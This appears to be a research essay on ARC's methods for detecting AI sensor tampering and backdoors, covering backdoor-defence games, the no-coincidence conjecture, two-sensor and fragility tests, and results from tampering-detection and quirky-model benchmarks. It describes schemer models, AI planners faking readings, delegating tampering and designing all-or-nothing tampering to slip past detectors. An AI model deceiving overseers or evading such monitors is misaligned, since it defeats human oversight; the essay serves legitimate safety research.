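The trigger reaches one leaf in f and another in f\*, and the two leaves give opposite outputs, so the functions disagree on every input that reaches both. If the trigger passes through 16 questions in f and k in f\*, then at least one input in 2¹⁶⁺ᵏ reaches both leaves. But a valid f\* can disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs. If ε is below one in 10 billion, k has to be at least 18, and the defender rejects. To hide such a rare change, the attacker has to put it at the bottom of a deep branch.

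The depth check makes defence faster than learning because it takes about as long as running the tree once. But fast algorithms can also learn small decision trees when they can choose which inputs to try, and a defender who has the tree can try any input. So small decision trees are not an example of a class that is efficient to defend but not to learn. Christiano and colleagues left open whether anyone can efficiently defend shallow circuits, a natural class that is too hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

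The depth check is what they call a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its output on this input. It is the closest thing in the paper to ARC's method, and Thomas Read found an example that shows how easily a similar check could fail. Take the formula f = x₄x₃, which outputs 1 when bits 3 and 4 are both 1, and compare it with

f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means "or". The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. A defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values on that input, but there isn't one. Every gate in f\* receives every combination on at least an eighth of random inputs, and this remains true for longer formulas of the same pattern, however rare the trigger becomes.

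If we multiply out the brackets, f\* becomes x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, and the extra part is visible. In a 30-bit version, that part would be true for about one random input in 500 million. The same function can therefore look normal at every gate or contain an obvious anomaly, depending on how we write it. So in ARC's method, an explanation that only follows a model's computation step by step may have no piece corresponding to the tampering. The search for explanations would have to include ways of reorganising the computation.

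### From planted backdoors to tampering

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the game to schemers. Here f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is the schemer, the attacker is the training process, and the trigger is an input that indicates the model is no longer in training.

The positive result from the unlimited case does not apply very well to deceptive models. ARC argues that ε would be small enough for defence to be possible, since training would remove frequent deceptive behaviour. But the defender wins by training fresh models, and those could be deceptive for the same reason as the first. The strategy also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would choose its moment by careful reasoning.

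Sensor tampering differs from the game even more. A planner that searches for good-looking forecasts does not pick its plan at random. More importantly, f\* and f give different outputs at the trigger, and the defender's vote detects that difference. In a case of tampering, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. If developers trained a hundred new predictors and took a vote, the accurate ones would all forecast the same picture, so the vote would miss the tampering and only a mechanistic defence could detect it.

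The impossibility result is only a warning for trained networks, because its attacker deliberately scrambles the circuit. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such scrambling. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people can read so little of existing networks. Nobody has proved that this looser obfuscation defeats efficient defenders. But ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, and the theorem shows that no efficient method can work for every circuit if it has only the finished circuit, the input and some examples.

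Developers have more than that. They have the training data and can record each step of training, much as someone watching the attacker would see K. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a defender who watches training, but they may still lack a defence. The Alignment Research Center says only that information about training can "perhaps" make detection feasible, and it suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation.

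That version would be easy to win against this particular attacker, because its computation starts from the key K. A record of real training contains no single key, only a long series of weights, and each set may be as hard to read as the last. The record also has to start early enough. If developers begin with a network that somebody else has already scrambled, they can watch all the later training without seeing the key. The Alignment Research Center's later plans still depend on using the training record, because it accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

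The theorem also doesn't cover advice about the model's structure, such as K. It is still unknown whether suitable advice exists for models that no attacker built.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman's post for the Alignment Research Center, proposes a precise conjecture about when such advice exists. It starts from mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find some explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

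Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit and an advice string and meets two conditions:

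- For every circuit C with the property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so. The chance that none would is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Gay and colleagues (2025) proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent, which supports the claim that P is rare. Some circuits do have P, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and this fact could serve as the advice.

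Requiring only 99 percent makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim that short proofs exist. At 100 percent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. ARC, like most experts, thinks NP = coNP is false. Because V may be wrong about one random circuit in a hundred, it can accept any structure that *might* produce P. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest has P with a probability of about 37 percent, and V can accept it without determining whether it has P.

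There is little evidence in favour. ARC has tried small reversible circuits, and Neyman reports that those with the property P have a very obvious structure that explains it. ARC also proved a similar principle for networks of points and lines, where the coincidence is an excess of triangles. A network with three groups of 10,000 points, and a one in a hundred chance of a line between any two points in different groups, should have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A fast verifier can certify a network with far more than 10 million, using advice that it would almost never accept for a random network. ARC concluded that triangles were too simple a setting for it to learn much about circuits.

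Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One critic argues that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". For example, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. Hilton replies that this is unsurprising, because anyone who looks at enough programs will find some that stop at step 100. By contrast, ARC chose P to be so unlikely that chance should not produce it in *any* circuit. This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't show that when a large circuit has P, the reason is short enough to write down.

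Later work has clarified the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to reduce the verifier's 1 percent error rate by translating each circuit into another one and running the verifier on both. Circuits with property P pass both times, while some circuits wrongly accepted the first time fail the second. If each round caught a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 22 rounds would bring the rate below 0.1 percent. This requires the extra assumption that every round catches at least some fixed share of them, and Hilton doesn't see why that should be true. The paper leans towards the conjecture being false, but notes that proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

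The conjecture may also be impossible to prove true. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because they could probably never rule out a circuit that has P by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the question closer to AI. They studied very wide neural networks with random weights and asked when the outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. For this, the activation function, which each neuron applies to the signal it receives, must be nonlinear and have an average of zero over normally distributed signals. If the average is not zero, every layer adds something that all inputs share, and their outputs stay correlated. The common activation function tanh meets both conditions, as does ReLU,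 another common one, if it is shifted down by about 0.4.

They then state the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, this is too common to be much of a coincidence. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 percent of random networks have none. No verifier could then meet both conditions, because it would have to accept that 37 percent but at most 1 percent of random networks overall. The property would be rare again if it covered only half of the outputs, so this seems to be a slip in the statement, not a flaw in the idea. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

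### Explaining a circuit and sorting its inputs

The conjecture is about whether explanations exist and does not directly address how to tell mechanisms apart. The verifier receives a circuit and advice about the circuit as a whole, but no particular input, and it does not have to identify which of two mechanisms produced an output. The Alignment Research Center likewise treats telling mechanisms apart as a separate problem from explaining behaviour. For example, people can explain why so many numbers pass the Fermat test without knowing whether a particular number that passes is prime.

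The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice. Suppose someone scrambles the circuit that flips every bit with an obfuscator. Short advice still exists. It can consist of the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which the verifier can use to repeat the scrambling and check the result. But a person who has only the scrambled circuit may have no efficient way to work this out. Reversible circuits have this problem as much as other circuits do, and Canetti, Chamon and colleagues even propose using them to build a general obfuscator. The conjecture and the theorem about backdoors could therefore both be true.

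The conjecture matters more to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method if it is false than if it is true. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different line of research. Without an explanation of the model's behaviour in training, the method would have no normal reason to compare with the reason for a new forecast.

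## Can ARC's finer tests separate tampering from success?

The basic detection rule flags any forecast with an unusual explanation. This is a crude test for tampering because a good plan can be unusual too. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. If the training set contains no nanobots, the rule may well flag the rescue.

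ARC has had two ideas for using more specific facts about tampering. One is that untampered sensors agree because they all detect the same thing. The other is that a tamperer has to fake each reading, so incomplete tampering should leave readings that contradict each other.

### Two sensors and one glider

ARC explains the first idea, the two-sensor test, using gliders in the Game of Life. In empty space, a glider moves one cell across and one cell down every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to cover the 25 cells between sensors A and B. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A (the A-B pattern) on about 0.0001 percent of steps. Scientists see this pattern on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. They don't know the rules of the game, so they train a model to predict the readings and look inside it for the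 reason the pattern is so common.

In ARC's example, the model fills a grid at random, with 10 percent of the cells alive, and runs the game for 1,000 steps. Treating every cell as independent gives no connection between the sensors. ARC improves this argument by adding that a glider has about a 0.004 percent chance of starting in any given place, will probably meet nothing on its way, and will then set off both sensors. The estimated rate of both sensors going off is then about 0.004 percent, which is less than half the real figure but 40 times the rate expected by chance.

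A fuller argument might also include coincidences, at 0.0001 percent, and acorns, at 0.000001 percent. Gliders would then cause about 97.5 percent of the patterns, so an explanation covering 99.9 percent of them would have to include coincidences. But coincidences add nothing to the *correlation*, which is how much more often the pattern appears than it would by chance. Gliders account for more than 99.9 percent of the correlation, so an explanation of it needs only gliders.

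The explanation still covers how gliders form, so the basic rule would probably flag a glider from a glider gun. The two-sensor test tries to avoid this by tracing events back from A and B only as far as their latest common cause, which here is the glider's flight past A towards B. The gun also affected both sensors, but earlier, so it shouldn't matter.

ARC puts three conditions on an explanation:

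1. It accounts for the correlation between A and B in the training set.
2. It accounts for A firing in the new case.
3. It accounts for B firing in the new case.

The test flags the new case if *any* explanation that meets all three conditions fails to account for the correlation there.

For the glider from the gun, the second and third conditions require the explanation to include the gun, because otherwise it would not explain why the sensors fired. To account for B, it must also include the fact that a glider passed A and met no debris. The first condition requires it to include the general fact that such a glider reaches B 100 steps later. Together these two facts produce the A-B pattern, so every permitted explanation includes the pattern, and the glider passes the test.

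If one glider hits A and another happens to hit B at the right moment, an explanation can account for each firing without connecting them, so the test flags the case. ARC expects the same result if a glider passes A and crashes, and its debris produces a new glider heading for B. ARC hopes the test would not flag a glider whose path a machine has cleared. That is more likely if the scientists ask specifically about the 100-step delay, which the glider's motion explains no matter what cleared the path.

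### The camera and the pressure plate

The Alignment Research Center applies the test to a vault that has a camera, and a pressure plate under the diamond. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu says the aim is for the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but that it can be in the vault for any reason. So a new way of protecting the diamond should pass the test, as long as the sensors are detecting the diamond.

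ARC describes the explanation as a set of links, and the test looks for one it can drop:

| Link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, or a clever defence → diamond safe | Yes | The readings depend on it when the diamond is safe |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good, and plate looks good | Yes | It accounts for each reading when the diamond is safe |
| Variation in whether the diamond is safe → correlation between camera and plate | Yes | It accounts for nearly all the correlation in training |
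| Robber tampers → camera looks good, and plate looks good | Yes | It accounts for each reading when a robber tampers |
| Variation in tampering → correlation between camera and plate | No | Tampering is too rare in training to require it |

If the AI stops a thief in a new way, the first three links account for both readings and their agreement, so the plan passes the test. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the test flags the plan.

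Xu argues that a heuristic argument need not draw every conclusion that follows from its parts. An explanation can therefore include that the camera looks good and that the plate looks good, but drop the last link, that both do. He concedes that this sounds absurd, because the last link seems to follow from the other two. But the argument can assume, for example, that the two sensors never malfunction together. If they do so once in 1,000 training cases, that assumption removes about a thousandth of the explanation in training, but all of it in a case where both malfunction.

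In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half the training cases, and both sensors look good in exactly those cases. If a good reading counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, each sensor averages 0.5. If the sensors were independent, both would look good in a quarter of cases instead of half.

In a single case where both readings look good, each is 0.5 above its average. A natural measure of the correlation in that case is the product of the two differences, 0.25. An explanation of both differences contains everything needed to calculate the product, so the test works only if the rules for explanations let the explanation stop before the multiplication. ARC admits it isn't clear what a correlation on a single example means. It thinks it can make sense of the idea using cumulant propagation, but is not sure that the test will work. It mostly set the test aside until it knew more about how explanations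 work.

### Does the second sensor catch more tampering?

The last two conditions only remove false alarms and cannot make the test catch more tampering. The basic rule takes the lowest score among all adequate explanations, while the two-sensor test considers only those that also account for each reading in the new case. Removing explanations cannot reduce the lowest score, so when both methods are applied to explanations of why the two sensors look good together, the two-sensor test never flags a plan that the basic rule passes. A shared-explanation case scores 1 on every adequate explanation, so it still scores 1 on the two-sensor test.

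Adding the sensor can still help, because it changes the behaviour to be explained. Suppose the camera freezes on its last good frame on 1 percent of training nights, and ε is 0.1 percent. Freezing then accounts for too much of the good-looking footage for the explanation to leave it out. A planner could let a thief in on a night when the predictor predicts that the camera will freeze. In this shared-explanation case, a rule that considered only the camera would pass the theft, because the footage would look good for one of the normal reasons.

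Suppose we add a pressure plate that sticks on 1 percent of nights, independently of the camera. The two fail together on only 0.01 percent of nights, so an adequate explanation can leave out joint failures, and the rule flags a theft on a night when both fail. But if a power cut freezes both sensors on 1 percent of nights, the explanation has to include power cuts because they account for too much of the sensors' agreement, and the rule misses a theft during one. A second sensor therefore lets the rule catch tampering that exploits independent faults, but not tampering that exploits a fault both sensors share.

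### When one object drives both sensors

An intruder who tampers with both sensors is also a common cause of their readings. ARC's links include this case, since "robber tampers" leads to both the camera and the plate. The test flags the robber because the explanation of the training set can account for the sensors' agreement without that cause.

The AI's desire for good readings could also be a common cause. Xu's earlier, tentative reply to Filan applies here, because the desire alone does not explain how an action affects each sensor.

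Xu illustrates the test with five levers. Flipping levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops a robber, lever 4 turns on the first sensor, and lever 5 turns on the second. Each lever costs a dollar, so the planner can fake the readings for $2 or save the diamond for $3. An explanation of the cheaper plan can describe what levers 4 and 5 each do and leave out how their effects combine, so the test flags that plan.

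A fake diamond is more difficult because one object affects both sensors. ARC suggests an experiment in a small grid world where a robot pushes around a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. Cameras record colours and a plate measures weight. ARC considers a robot that cheats by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and a different object, of the right weight, onto the plate. The test should flag this just as it flags two separate gliders. But the robot might find a single rock with the right colour and weight, and push it onto the plate in view of the cameras.

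The result then depends on how the predictor represents the rock. If the predictor tracks colour and weight separately, an explanation can use the colour to account for the cameras and the weight to account for the plate, without including why the two occur together. In training they occur together because the object is the diamond, but here it is because the robot chose a matching rock. ARC rejects the atomic replica of a strawberry for much the same reason, so the test should flag the rock.

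But the predictor might keep a single record of "diamond-like object on the plate" and derive both readings from it. The explanation then has to include the swap to account for the readings, and the link from the record to both sensors to account for their agreement in training. Every permitted explanation therefore covers the theft, and the test passes it. The basic rule would have caught this theft because its explanation could leave out the swap. The two-sensor test accepts new defences because it is less sensitive to how the object came to be there, and it accepts the fake for the same reason.

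More varied sensors would make a fake harder to produce. Anything that looks like the diamond can fool two cameras, but it must also have the right weight to fool a camera and a plate that measures weight. A fake that matched the diamond on every sensor would still pass if the predictor recorded that match as one fact.

Legitimate improvements to the sensors are also a problem. Filan asks about an AI that helps the people watching the cameras notice more, which could change how the readings agree. Xu isn't sure how the test would handle this. If developers added a sixth camera to five existing ones, he expects the AI would ignore it at first. Developers would have to collect a new trusted training set, using the first five cameras to check what the sixth shows.

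### Half-finished tampering

The second proposal relies on tampering being fragile. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that honest readings are coherent because the sensors reflect a coherent world, while faked readings are coherent because somebody designed them to be. ARC does not seem to have published the test based on this idea. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives the fullest account. He thinks ARC's two-sensor test was the precursor to this proposal, but warns that he may have seriously misunderstood the proposal.

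As he describes it, developers delete parts of a plan and have the predictor forecast what the sensors would then show. If somebody tampers with only one camera, that camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI carries out only part of an honest plan, it may fail to lock the door and lose the diamond, but both cameras will show that the diamond is gone. Developers would therefore treat a plan as tampering if *any* part of it, carried out alone, led to contradictory readings.

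Xu's levers show how this would work:

| Levers flipped | Diamond | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Safe | On | On | No |
| Only one or two of 1, 2 and 3 | Stolen | Off | Off | No |
| 4 and 5 | Stolen | On | On | No |
| Only 4 | Stolen | On | Off | Yes |
| Only 5 | Stolen | Off | On | Yes |

Half of the dishonest plan produces a contradiction, but no part of the honest plan does. This test doesn't compare the new plan with the training set, so it doesn't matter whether an honest defence is unusual. It also doesn't matter whether tampering and success have the same explanation. The fragility test could therefore resolve some shared-explanation cases that the two-sensor test cannot, when the AI has to tamper with each sensor separately.

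### Which parts should developers delete?

Matolcsi first objects that nobody knows how to carry out the test. If plans were in English, developers could delete half the sentences without any theory of explanation, but ARC is concerned with plans that people cannot read. Matolcsi thinks even crude deletions might reveal something, and he supports related experiments that add noise to a model's internal values. But he doesn't see how ARC's work on explanations would help. A predictor trained on complete plans may also make poor forecasts for fragments.

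His account may be out of date in places. The Alignment Research Center says in its more recent overview that his posts leave out much of what it now considers central. The center hopes to track structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate quantities that matter for safety.

Researchers can find contradictory readings without deleting anything if some attempts at tampering fail on their own. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values. The probe learns to tell trusted examples from examples with inconsistent measurements, and it sometimes also detects tampering that makes every measurement look good. This encouraging result suggests that failed and successful tampering can look similar inside a model, but it doesn't test whether deleting parts of a plan would work.

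Another objection is that there are too many combinations to try. A plan with 30 parts has more than a billion possible subsets. Matolcsi is not very worried, because he expects some efficient search to work. The search would be easy in simple cases. Suppose the AI needs ten steps to fake each of two cameras, and no step affects both. Deleting any one step ruins one fake and leaves the other intact. If each step instead had an even chance of being deleted, both fakes would usually fail, and only about one attempt in 500 would leave exactly one working.

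A planner that searched for ways past the test could make the tampering all-or-nothing. It could add a signal that starts both fake pictures, and send it only when both are ready. If developers deleted any one step, including the signal, neither picture would start, so the cameras would agree. A single fake diamond of the right colour and weight also passes the test, because deleting the action that puts it on the pedestal makes both sensors show that the diamond is missing.

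### Delegated tampering

An AI could also hire people or build another AI to tamper with the sensors. Its plan might then contain only one relevant action, the order to start. Nobody tampers if developers delete that order, but otherwise the hired people or the other AI do the whole job. Matolcsi points out that carrying out only part of such a plan will probably produce a good result or a bad one, but not an incoherent one.

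The Alignment Research Center says that many plans for tampering are frightening only because they create outside agents and leave the work to them. It suggests that people closely supervise the AI's actions for signs of delegation. This would help if people could recognise an order or a new agent, but delegation would be harder to spot in plans they cannot read.

ARC might instead delete parts of the *explanation* for the good readings. In a tampering case, that explanation would include the facts that the hired people will tamper with the first camera and that they will tamper with the second. Deleting either fact should make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi thinks this may be what ARC intends, but he never understood how it would work. When the AI honestly protects the diamond, it succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the forecast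 incoherent. With a camera and a pressure plate, it plausibly would, because a floating diamond could stay in view without pressing on the plate.

Developers would therefore need a rule about what they may delete. They could protect everything the explanation needs for the training set, which would include gravity but not the hired tamperers. The test would then be very similar to the two-sensor test and would probably miss the same single fake.

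Deleting one camera's part of the explanation requires each camera to have its own part. The explanation may instead be what Matolcsi calls teleological, meaning that it accounts for an event by someone's goal and their ability to achieve it. For example, he expects to find food in a shop because the staff are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job, although he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. (ARC has used "teleological" for a different idea, explaining a forecast by the training that produced the model.)

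People could hardly explain events involving other people without sometimes reasoning that something will happen because a competent agent wants it to. But this reasoning is dangerous here, because "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will show one" is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the pictures. If the AI gives the job to somebody else, the same problem arises with whoever does it.

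Xu's demand for more detail helps only if the predictor computes those details. Suppose that in training the AI often hires security firms and tells them to keep the sensor readings normal, and they always do this by guarding the diamond. The predictor learns the shortcut that a competent firm with these instructions will produce normal readings. The AI then hires a firm that steals the diamond and fakes both readings. The shortcut still predicts the readings correctly, so further training on them would not correct it.

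This theft would pass every test described so far. The basic rule cannot leave out the shortcut, because the shortcut accounts for too much of the training set. The two-sensor test cannot leave it out either, because the firm's goal is a common cause that explains much of the sensors' agreement in training. If developers delete the order to the firm, another thief may take the diamond, but both sensors will show that it is gone.

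According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual answer is that the explanation needs to contain only the information the AI has. If the predictor has no information about what the firm will do, it can't tell that the diamond will disappear, and ARC would not count the case as a counterexample. But the predictor might infer the firm's intentions for another purpose, such as forecasting whether the diamond will turn up at an auction. It would then contain the missing information, although its forecast for the sensors would not depend on it.

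ARC could reply that developers should treat auction reports as another sensor. A forecast that the diamond was both in the vault and on sale would then expose the theft. That is a good answer if developers think of the right reports in advance, but it depends on adding sensors, which ARC did not want to rely on. Matolcsi says he never understood how ARC would turn its answer into a usable rule.

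### When an honest AI defends the cameras

The fragility test can also flag an AI that protects the sensors from somebody else. Suppose a robber plans to steal the diamond and make two cameras falsely show it in place. An honest AI guards the diamond and both cameras. If developers delete the parts of its plan that guard the diamond and the second camera, the robber takes the diamond and tampers with that camera. The first camera then shows an empty pedestal while the second shows a diamond, so the test flags the honest plan.

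Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution. He considers it fairly serious, but less so than not knowing how to carry out the test. Developers would need to know whether the AI's tampering or the robber's caused a contradiction, and they could not tell from the readings alone.

The two-sensor test should do better here. The explanation of each picture has to include the AI's defence of that camera and of the diamond, and the pictures then agree because the diamond is safe. Developers could reject a plan only if both tests flagged it, which would let this plan through, but a tamperer would then need to get past only one test. Rejecting any plan that either test flagged would catch more tampering, but an AI that defended the cameras would again look like one that had tampered with them.

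## What do experiments on trained models show?

Nobody can yet run ARC's tests on a trained neural network, but other researchers have tried simpler detectors, which mostly look for unusual patterns in a model's internal values. These often miss the cases they should catch. The good and bad cases may share a mechanism, which would be a serious problem for ARC, or the mechanisms may differ and the detector may be too weak to pick up the difference. Either would produce a low score, so we need other evidence from the same experiments to tell which explanation is right.

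### Four datasets of fake successes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes four datasets for testing detectors. For each dataset, the researchers trained a language model to read a text and predict several measurements. In a trusted set of easy cases, the measurements always match the truth. In a harder, untrusted set, the measurements sometimes all look good even though the outcome is bad. The detector has to separate these fakes from real successes, and its developers never see a labelled fake.

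| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | How a fake arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A list in a short Python program still contains a diamond | Shine, hardness, and whether the list's printed description includes "Diamond" | The program removes the diamond, then adds a hard rock or rewrites the code that does the checking |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
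| Text properties | A passage meets a certain condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether the program passes each test | A wrong program passes every test |

The last dataset uses the word "tampering" loosely. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead returns twice the first. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, although nobody has interfered with them.

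The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a better score than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared simple baselines, such as training a model on the trusted set alone, with four main alternatives:

- **Evidence probe.** This is the probe that learns from inconsistent measurements, in the hope that failed and successful tampering look alike inside the model.
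- **Dirtiness probe.** This learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones. It relies on fakes looking less like the trusted cases than real successes do.
- **Concept erasure.** This removes the information in the model's internal values that shows, in a simple linear way, whether all the measurements look good. It then trains a probe on what remains.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** This retrains the model so that its prediction that *all* measurements look good depends on the outcome and not on clues about tampering.

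The detectors did best on the diamond data, where the evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the stories, all three probing methods beat the baselines and the evidence probe did best, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The evidence and dirtiness probes also beat the baselines on text properties. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

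These results come from models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so they are only a starting point for judging what current models and methods could achieve. In a later post on experimental work in this area, Erik Jenner calls most of the methods pretty simple and thinks better ones probably exist. The datasets are also artificial. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords in the diamond programs with random letters, the detectors' scores were quite similar, which suggests that the models relied little on what they had learned about code. A detector that works on these programs may be exploiting patterns in how the researchers generated them.

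### Did the models register the difference?

For comparison, the researchers trained another probe using the correct answers for the untrusted cases, which a real developer would not have. On the stories, this probe was close to perfect, and on text properties it beat every detector. The models' internal values therefore differed between real and fake successes, and the detectors missed a difference that was there. (For the diamond data, the paper contradicts itself, with one passage saying that four methods came close to this probe and another that none did.)

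Some of the worst scores also point to a weak detector. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. They could not have done this consistently if real and fake successes looked the same inside the model. The probes had learned a feature that separates the two, but applied it in the wrong direction.

However, a probe trained on the correct answers can also find information that the model does not use for its forecast, such as the theft in the earlier example of the dishonest security firm. So the probe's success shows that the model has the information, but not that the forecasts have different mechanisms.

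Among these datasets, function correctness is the most plausible place to look for a shared mechanism. Redwood's researchers suggest that the predictor may only look for mistakes in the lines that each test runs, and never check whether the whole function is correct. For the test 1 + 1, it could compute the faulty function's output, 2, and compare it with the expected answer, just as it would for a correct function. It would not need to evaluate 3 + 5, for which the faulty function returns 6.

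If the model works this way, real and fake successes have the same explanation. But the model may then lack the information that the function is wrong, and ARC would not count the case. Another, simpler reason for the low scores is that the models hardly understood the task, which limits any detector that relies on their understanding. They were bad at predicting the test results, and even the probe with the correct answers did badly.

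Exclusion fine-tuning is the closest of these methods to ARC's two-sensor test. It assumes that the model computes whether the diamond is there, computes separate clues about tampering with each measurement, and combines them. The researchers train the model to predict individual measurements on all the data. They train the joint prediction, that all measurements look good, only on cases that cannot be fakes, either because they are trusted or because at least one measurement looks bad. The joint prediction should then depend on whether the diamond is there and not on the tampering clues.

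The good score on the diamond data probably has a different cause. A version that left out the untrusted cases with good measurements scored 0.90, slightly more than the full method. The researchers also describe a model on which the method would fail. This model first predicts each measurement from either the diamond or a clue about tampering, then combines the predictions. The last step is the same for real and fake successes, but the earlier steps differ. The method could therefore fail because real and fake successes share some computation, even if they don't share an explanation, since an explanation could still leave out the tampering clues.

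### Models trained to be wrong

In other experiments, researchers train a model to follow a flawed rule in some contexts, so that they know when its answers should have an unusual cause. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should accept "27 + 45 = 82" for Bob but reject it for Alice. In another task, the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and under Bob's rule the answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains words such as "not" and "never".

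A detector trained only on easy Alice questions scored 0.95 on average at telling hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions, but it could have relied on the absence of the name Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made it harder to rely on the name by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with names absent from the trusted set. Scores fell on many tasks, which supports the suspicion that the earlier detector had relied on the name.

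They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with several types of information:

- **Activations**, the values that the model computes internally.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if a particular component gave its average output instead.
- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how much such changes would harm a probe that predicts the model's answer.
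- **Sparse autoencoder features**, which a second network produces by breaking the activations into many parts, only a few of them active at once.

A scoring rule then measures how unusual each case is. One rule, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case is from the trusted average, allowing for how much each value normally varies. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether a case is more isolated than its neighbours. In the "online" setting, the detector has only trusted data, as it would when trying to catch the first case of tampering. In the "offline" setting, it also has the unlabelled test cases and can look for ways they differ as a group from the trusted data.

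The table shows the best score for each task after combining results across the models' layers.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 1.000 | Flawed rule not learned |
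| Sentence pairs | 0.957 | 0.814 | Flawed rule not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.637 | Flawed rule not learned |

These figures overstate the performance a developer could expect, since the developer would not know in advance which detector would do best. On Mistral, the online detectors averaged only 0.736 for sentence pairs. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks. They also concluded that the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

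### Two failures that better detectors repaired

On the sentence pairs, the local outlier factor applied to Mistral scored 0.513 with activations, hardly better than guessing, but 0.957 with attribution. Both scores come from the same model and the same questions, so a difference in mechanism cannot explain the gap. Someone who had tried only activations might have wrongly concluded that the model produced Alice's and Bob's answers in the same way.

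Results on Sentiment were similar. No online detector scored above 0.760 on Mistral, but an offline detector using activations reached 0.975. The two kinds of case differed inside the model, and the offline detector found the difference by examining many test cases together. Every Bob case in the experiment followed the same flawed rule, so this method would be less useful against real tampering if each case were of a new kind.

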